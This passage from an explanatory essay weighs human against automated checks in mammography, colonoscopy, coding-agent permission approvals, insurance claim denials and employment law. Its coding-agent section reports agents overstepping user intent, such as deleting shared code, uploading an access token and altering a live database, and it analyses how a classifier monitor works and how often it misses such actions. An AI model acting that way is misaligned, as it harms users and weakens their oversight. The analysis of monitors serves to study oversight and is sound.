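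Software updates raise a similar problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed (44.5% and 45.0%). An update can therefore improve detection of cancers that radiologists already find without improving detection of those they miss. A hospital that installs the newer version because of MASAI's results should check how it performs on interval cancers.

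### Could the last reader go too?

Among the first 40,000 women in the trial's AI group, about 30,000 had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found only six cancers among them, or one for every 100 hours of reading, which makes it tempting to skip the radiologists' reading for women with these scores.

MASAI does not justify removing these readers, because a radiologist examined all of those mammograms. The six cancers are only the ones that a reader found, and the reader had already seen the low score. Software that analyses only images also lacks some of the radiologist's information. In the single-reading group, about a quarter of recalls followed symptoms that the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme without readers would need another way to act on those reports.

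Full automation has passed a trial elsewhere in medicine. Sánchez describes a study of 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Mammography would need its own trial, with interval cancers as the main outcome.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

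A reader who works alone must be able to find a cancer that the software has scored as low risk. If years of working with AI weaken that ability, a system that was safe during its trial could become less safe later. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence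 interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. One possible explanation is that doctors who are used to the AI's marks search less actively without them.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland suspending its screening colonoscopies, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

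Those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies even with the AI on, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others.

If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on trials of AI, because doctors who have come to depend on AI will do worse without it in the control group, making the AI look better than it is. MASAI could have had this problem, since the same radiologists read for both groups. But its control group's detection rate, 5.0 per 1,000, was about the same as the programme's rate before the trial, so there is no clear sign of it.

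A later study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
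|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, it could persist in hospitals that keep using AI.

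The Norwegian result is also weaker than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Non-inferiority tests are useful because they check whether the data rule out a loss larger than a set margin. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

How much a loss of skill matters depends on what doctors still need the skill for. Budzyń and colleagues cite trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. Suppose a hospital gets that benefit, its AI is unavailable for 1% of colonoscopies, and its doctors' unaided detection has fallen by 6 percentage points. In 1,000 colonoscopies, the AI would help doctors find adenomas in about 79 more patients, while the lost skill would lead them to miss adenomas in fewer than one, on average. Occasional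 breakdowns are therefore a weak reason to avoid AI. The loss of skill matters far more if it also makes doctors worse at noticing what the AI misses while it is running.

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may be redirecting their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as they can still cope when the AI fails or misleads them. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 real colonoscopies they did without it for practice, so simulated cases are better for practice where they are realistic enough.

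## Coding agents: replacing a human approval with an automated one

The Swedish screening trial removed one of two human readers. Many programmers now go further and let one AI system approve another's actions without human review. The systems taking those actions are *coding agents*, programs built on language models that carry out whole software tasks. To fix a broken login page, for example, an agent reads the project's files, edits the code, runs commands on the programmer's computer, checks the results and tries again until the page works.

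Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a single command from a coding agent can delete a folder or send a password to another computer, and that the finished code may show no sign of it. Agents have therefore usually asked the user's permission before running commands. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, keeps a log of incidents in which its models have deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) attributes these incidents to overeager models that went beyond what the user intended.

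A coding agent waits until the user answers, so the time pressure comes from people who want the work finished, not from physics or a faster rival. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one said that careful approval defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Since people choose this time limit, a comparison with automated approval should include careful human checking.

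### How auto mode works

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, the classifier, takes over most approvals. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Pass.** Low-risk actions, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without a check.
2. **Quick check.** The classifier gives an immediate yes or no to each remaining action. Anthropic tells it to block when in doubt.
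3. **Second look.** If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding.
4. **Block.** The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions return to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar feature. OpenAI's reason for using a separate reviewer is that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat a request for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

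Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look therefore makes auto mode less safe in exchange for fewer interruptions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second look prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. That is a good trade if a needless block delays the agent by a few seconds and the dangerous action can be undone, but a bad one if the action destroys a company's only copy of its customer records.

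With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. An attentive user would have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant.

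### One dangerous command per session

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, since only the text had changed.

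The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the total from 937 to 943. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were worse at catching the commands it missed.

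Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this problem *approval fatigue*, meaning that people stop paying attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue within the session also cannot fully explain the misses, because testers missed 83% of the commands even near the beginning. They may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, or may not have understood the commands.

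### Why people approve commands and reject plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if only one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99. Automated reviewers don't get tired, yet OpenAI reports that its own approves around 99% of the actions it examines.

When Claude presents a plan for a task and asks for approval, users reject 39% of the plans. The same people who approve commands with little scrutiny evidently do read some of what the agent shows them, which suggests that they review when a question seems to deserve it. But users can also reject a plan that is unsatisfactory without being dangerous, so the 39% does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

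Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the usual prompt for a command shows little more than the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt had included too little information about what the command would do.

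Developers describe much the same behavior. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, which would be a sensible way to ration attention. Most of the testers, however, approved a command that should have stood out, which casts some doubt on these reports.

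Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful with its permission prompts. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. Warning developers about the risk is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely before approving them.

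### How far the results can be trusted

Anthropic ran the August study on its own product and benefits if agents can work for hours without stopping. That is a reason to repeat the study, but a small bias in the method could not explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

The testers' situation matters more. They were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. In terms of the earlier calculation, *L* was close to zero for them, and they had little reason to read the fortieth prompt. Developers working on their own projects might do better, and they would also know which files matter. Even if the study describes ordinary users accurately, it compares auto mode with habitual clicking, since nobody in it was trying to review every command carefully.

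Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show which mode had more serious harm overall, because the safety systems may have flagged a different share of sessions in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions, giving auto mode the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic had advised, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both checks were equally good.

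Another test concerned *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with all permission checks turned off, so the test could show very little about how much protection auto mode adds.

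In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent commentary with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click. He notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm. This limit works even if no human or machine recognises a bad command, but an agent with less access can also do less of the work.

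*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested an early version of auto mode on harder tasks that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were of a different kind. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Still, a good record on clearly dangerous commands does not extend to vague requests. Asking the user makes most sense when a request is vague, because the classifier has to infer an intention that the user already knows.

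### Which human check is the right baseline?

Anthropic wrote in March that whether auto mode's 17% miss rate for overreaching actions is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Users who had turned off permission prompts were missing all such actions, so for them auto mode is a large improvement. Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

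Many users belong to the first group. Anthropic found that by the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had bypassed them at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* argues that, for much of the user base, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them evidently monitor the agent instead of approving each action. Monitoring works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but not when it deletes something before anyone can stop it.

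Whether to judge auto mode against the human check as it is or as it could be depends on who is choosing. A developer deciding how to work this afternoon should compare auto mode with how they will actually review prompts. If they know they approve prompts without reading them, the fact that a more patient person would catch more problems is not an argument against auto mode.

Anthropic is in a different position because it designed the prompts. If a company asks people hundreds of poorly explained questions and then shows that a machine answers them better, part of the machine's advantage comes from how the company designed the questions. The company should therefore also compare the machine with the best human check it could offer at a reasonable cost. That check must be one that has been built and tested, because an imaginary reviewer who never tires or errs would beat any machine.

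Some evidence suggests that people can do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven.

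This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, though the two are not directly comparable. Yan used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Participants had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, which may have made them more cautious. Some of the approvals may also not have been mistakes. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they welcomed the help.

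Asking fewer questions did not by itself make people stricter. In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the seven. Weighing the reasons in advance helps only if the resulting rule decides whether to allow the action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put most of the decisions off until the action came up. This group blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions.

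A better prompt can also limit the damage from inattention. In the 16-person study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 participants said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. In the ordinary version, that choice allowed every use of the tool. The researchers' redesign confined each such permission to a specific boundary, so people could keep clicking by habit and still grant less access.

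None of these studies compared auto mode with an improved human check on developers' own projects, so nobody knows which would work better. Automated checks can also be improved. In a test by Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026), an agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode, which the researchers ran with a substitute for Anthropic's classifier model. With an experimental approver that took each command's effects into account, the figure fell to 6.7%. A fair comparison would test both the human and automated checks in their current form, or both in an improved form.

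### When to keep the human check

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A rough calculation shows where that advice makes sense. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions that need a check, and two are dangerous. The classifier catches 83% of dangerous actions, as in the March test. A careful developer spends 30 seconds on each action and catches 95% of the dangerous ones, though that percentage is a guess. Reviewing everything by hand instead of using auto mode would take more than eight hours and stop an extra 0.24 dangerous actions on average. That is about 35 hours of review for each extra dangerous action stopped, which is more time than most work justifies.

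Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 actions affect a live system, and that one of the two dangerous actions is among them. Reviewing only those 20 takes ten minutes, which works out to less than an hour and a half of review for each extra dangerous action stopped. A company that could lose its customers' data should readily spend that time.

Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for routine work but checks each action by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic, the vendor, chose these success stories, but the rule is sensible.

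The rule depends on the developer reading the 20 prompts. If the developer catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, moving those decisions from the classifier to the developer makes the live system less safe. The developer needs few enough prompts to read each one, and enough information in each to see what the command will do.

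## Insurance denials and account deactivations: when others bear the errors

A developer who approves a dangerous command usually risks their own project, but when a health insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the patient has to pay. In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His health plan's administrator, Cigna, refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary in a letter signed by one of its own doctors. ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated the case with The Capitol Forum, found that the same doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

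### How PxDx works

The refusal came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It works roughly like this:

1. **List.** Cigna lists certain tests and treatments, with the conditions for which it accepts each one.
2. **Match.** A computer compares the diagnosis on each claim with the list. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically.
3. **Sign-off.** If they don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can approve the refusal.

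Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the insurer's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At one minute each, the claims would have taken 5,000 hours, which is about 14 doctors working full time for the two months.

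Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a proposed class action in California, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". But a doctor who signs whatever a list produces is deferring to the list, whether or not it counts as an algorithm.

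The information doctors have may matter more than the time they spend reviewing a claim. An independent doctor eventually read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified. A reviewer who spent five minutes on the claim but saw only the codes might still have refused it. But access to records doesn't guarantee a better decision. On van Terheyden's first appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test.

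Cigna points out that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so a denial does not block care. This is a fair reply to the charge that PxDx endangers patients, although someone who has received one unexpected bill may skip the next test. The timing also means a careful check would delay only a payment, so the time limit is entirely Cigna's choice.

### Who gains from a wrong refusal?

Alan Muney, the doctor who led PxDx's development, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims unchecked because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives said that processing a refusal the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials estimated that this would cause 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Individual review would therefore have cost more than it saved, so the practical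 choice was between paying for every test and refusing some by list.

There is a reasonable case for the list. Unnecessary tests raise the cost of insurance for everyone, and a list based on good medical evidence would mostly refuse claims that the plan does not cover. Cigna's lawyers quote a sentence from ProPublica that says PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny". But that sentence appears in a passage giving Muney's view, so it is weak support for Cigna's defence.

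The two kinds of mistake fall on different people. A plan that pays for an unnecessary $350 test loses $350, but if it refuses to pay for a necessary one, it keeps the $350 and the patient loses it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx refusals. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, the plan would keep the money from 95 of every 100 wrong refusals. For a plan that looks only at its own claims bill, *L*, the loss from a wrong decision in the earlier calculation, is therefore negative for a wrong refusal. A reviewer who catches more of these errors costs the plan both wages and additional claims. Cigna only administers some of these plans, so the savings may go to an employer, but the patient still pays.

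One remedy is to automate only the approvals. The insurer pays for mistaken approvals, so it has good reason to look for them, and doctors can spend their time on the refusals. Cigna says it designed PxDx to speed up payment. A former executive told ProPublica that this explanation made no sense because Cigna had already been paying these claims.

In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim, which was for the benefits themselves. He let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to assess whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026, two of the original plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October as the date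 for the plaintiffs to seek class-action status, and the existing schedule set trial for 30 November 2027. The court had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

The second dispute concerns nH Predict, a program owned by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth manages rehabilitation in nursing homes for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older Americans. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients to predict what care the patient will need and when they can leave.

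Such a forecast could help a family plan, but Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, found that naviHealth pressured its staff to make patients' stays match it. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), from the Association of Health Care Journalists, recounts that the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the forecast length, and later within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm. *Denied by AI*, the series' entry for the Online Journalism Awards, adds that employees who strayed too far from the forecast risked losing their jobs.

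For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target reportedly applied overall, so long stays could offset short ones, but that gives staff less freedom than it seems. Suppose a case manager has 25 patients with an average forecast of 20 days, and the stays they need differ from their forecasts with a standard deviation of 8 days. Even if the forecasts are right on average, the average stay these 25 patients need will differ from the average forecast with a standard deviation of 1.6 days. A manager who gave every patient the right stay would meet the 1% target only about one time in ten. To meet it regularly, the manager would have to fit some patients' stays to the forecast.

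The target also makes the forecast's track record useless. If payment stops on the forecast day, many patients will leave that day because they can't afford to stay, and the forecast will look accurate.

NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves only as a guide, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Both accounts could be literally true, since a doctor might refer to Medicare's criteria when signing each refusal while the target determined which patients' cases reached the doctor and when.

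The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account but does not show that the additional refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, so other changes may explain part of the rise.

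The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them instead. UnitedHealth calls this a "faulty premise". In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. Those records should help show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027.

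In August, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) also argued that members had overpaid for their insurance because the price included a human review they did not get. On that theory, members lost money even if every denial was correct.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which they infer from their allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which makes the inference very weak.

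Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. Very different error rates could produce that result:

| | If 90% of refusals are wrong | If 10% of refusals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 180 (0.2%) | 180 (1.8%) |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 20 (0.2%) | 20 (0.02%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |

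The second column assumes that people with a good case are much more likely to appeal, which is plausible if their doctors encourage them. The appeals show only that at least 180 of the 100,000 refusals were wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800, and their error rate could even be higher than 90%, because the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. Cigna says its doctors will reverse a PxDx refusal if the patient supplies information showing the test was necessary. Such a refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, although Cigna could perhaps have asked for that information first.

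The 0.2% figure is also problematic because the complaint takes it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. PBS News Hour gives the same rate for 49 million refusals in 2021. But even at the 5% that Cigna expected for PxDx, 95,000 of the 100,000 refusals would go unexamined.

A high reversal rate still counts against the system, and an insurer that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to re-examine some of the denials that nobody appealed. If it pays the claims it loses on appeal without reviewing any others, its deference to the system looks merely convenient.

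### Following a score to avoid blame

The naviHealth employees who argued for longer stays evidently did not trust the forecast in those cases. Staff in their position may practice *self-protective deference*, following a system they believe is wrong because departing from it is risky for them.

Suppose a case manager gets one bad mark for departing from the forecast and 20 if someone discovers that they wrongly ended a patient's care. If only 2% of wrongful endings come to light, following a wrong forecast brings an average of 0.4 bad marks, so the manager does better by following it than by departing from it, even when certain that it is wrong. Training staff to recognise the software's mistakes would not change this. To change the incentive, the company would have to stop penalising justified departures, or more than 5% of wrongful endings would have to come to light.

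In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) similarly argues that when government staff face productivity targets and their superiors endorse an AI system, it becomes rational for each of them to rely on it. Spatola also reports experiments in which people who had come to rely on direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Staff who at first follow a score against their own judgment may therefore gradually lose the ability to recognize when it is wrong.

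An institution can encourage staff to agree with a system without threatening them. Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who opened files would have looked slow. ProPublica describes no similar score for how many of their refusals were correct. In the bail study described earlier, the algorithm's recommendation may have shielded judges from blame for releasing a defendant. When an institution rewards agreement or punishes disagreement, the rate at which staff agree with a system is weak evidence of whether they trust it.

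Following the system may not protect staff from blame for long. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. ProPublica's article named several of the Cigna doctors who signed the refusal letters.

### What counts as a human decision in Europe

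Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

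The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it had not made the decision.

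After SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated even if a person signs it at the end. But the court did not say how much an automated result can influence a decision before it counts as automated. A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are approving decisions without reading them, and the same is true of permission prompts for coding agents.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts. Uber deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The cases date from 2018 to 2022. Hennis (2026) notes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the authority also found a second breach: Uber had not told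 drivers that software was making these decisions.

Uber is appealing the fine. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes all drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

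Uber has a better argument for speed in the fraud cases. If a driver seems to be cheating passengers now, suspending the account at once and having a person review the case within hours could be defensible, provided Uber compensates any driver it wrongly suspended. Low ratings build up over many trips, so waiting a day for someone to read the complaints would do the company little harm.

### California's SB 947

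California's governor signed SB 947, a law on automated decisions about employees, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, sets these rules for discipline and dismissal:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system.
- If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as work records or witness interviews.
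- If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
- The employee must receive a written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. They can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

The law also makes violations easier to prove. Once the authorities show that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

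The reviewer may use the same data as the machine and so miss its errors. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for two idle hours because the worker's scanner was broken. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find the same two idle hours and can call the output corroborated, whereas asking the supervisor would reveal the broken scanner. The law allows either check, and reading the log is quicker.

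An earlier version of the law would have been harder to satisfy this way. The California Legislature's analysis of that version, *SB 947*, describes a duty to conduct an "independent investigation" and a ban on using customer ratings as the only or main input to employment decisions. The earlier rules also covered deactivations like those in the Uber case. The final law contains none of these duties.

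The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and only the government can enforce the law, according to a law professor quoted in SmarterArticles. Suppose that a proper investigation costs $200 of a manager's time and that one violation in ten leads to a penalty. Skipping the investigation then costs the employer $50 on average, so the penalty alone gives the employer no reason to investigate. In court, the authorities can also seek punitive damages and legal costs, which could change the calculation.

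### Can a required signature do harm?

Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that "nobody wants to be fired by a machine", at least without a person looking at the record (California State Senate, *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on ‘robobosses’?*). The stronger argument for such rules is that an organisation that gains from its own errors will not pay to find them, so the law has to make it bear some of the cost. If Cigna's doctors had needed a minute for each claim, some of the 300,000 refusals would not have been worth making. Notices also help, because people who know why they lost their money or job can contest the decision, which reveals more errors.

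Employers object that the rules also burden good systems. SmarterArticles quotes an employers' lawyer who says "10 hoops" for each tool is unrealistic. The complaint is reasonable for small decisions, such as a warning that a manager can withdraw the next day, but weak for dismissal, which can cost a worker months of income.

A more serious criticism is that nominal review may be worse than none. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague promises of a "human in the loop" to companies' exaggerated environmental claims. It cites Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight can "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". It also points out that some GDPR rights apply only to solely automated decisions, so adding a person can remove a protection. A doctor's signature may also discourage appeals, because a patient who believes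 a doctor has studied the case has less reason to question the result. Van Terheyden was suspicious partly because he was a doctor.

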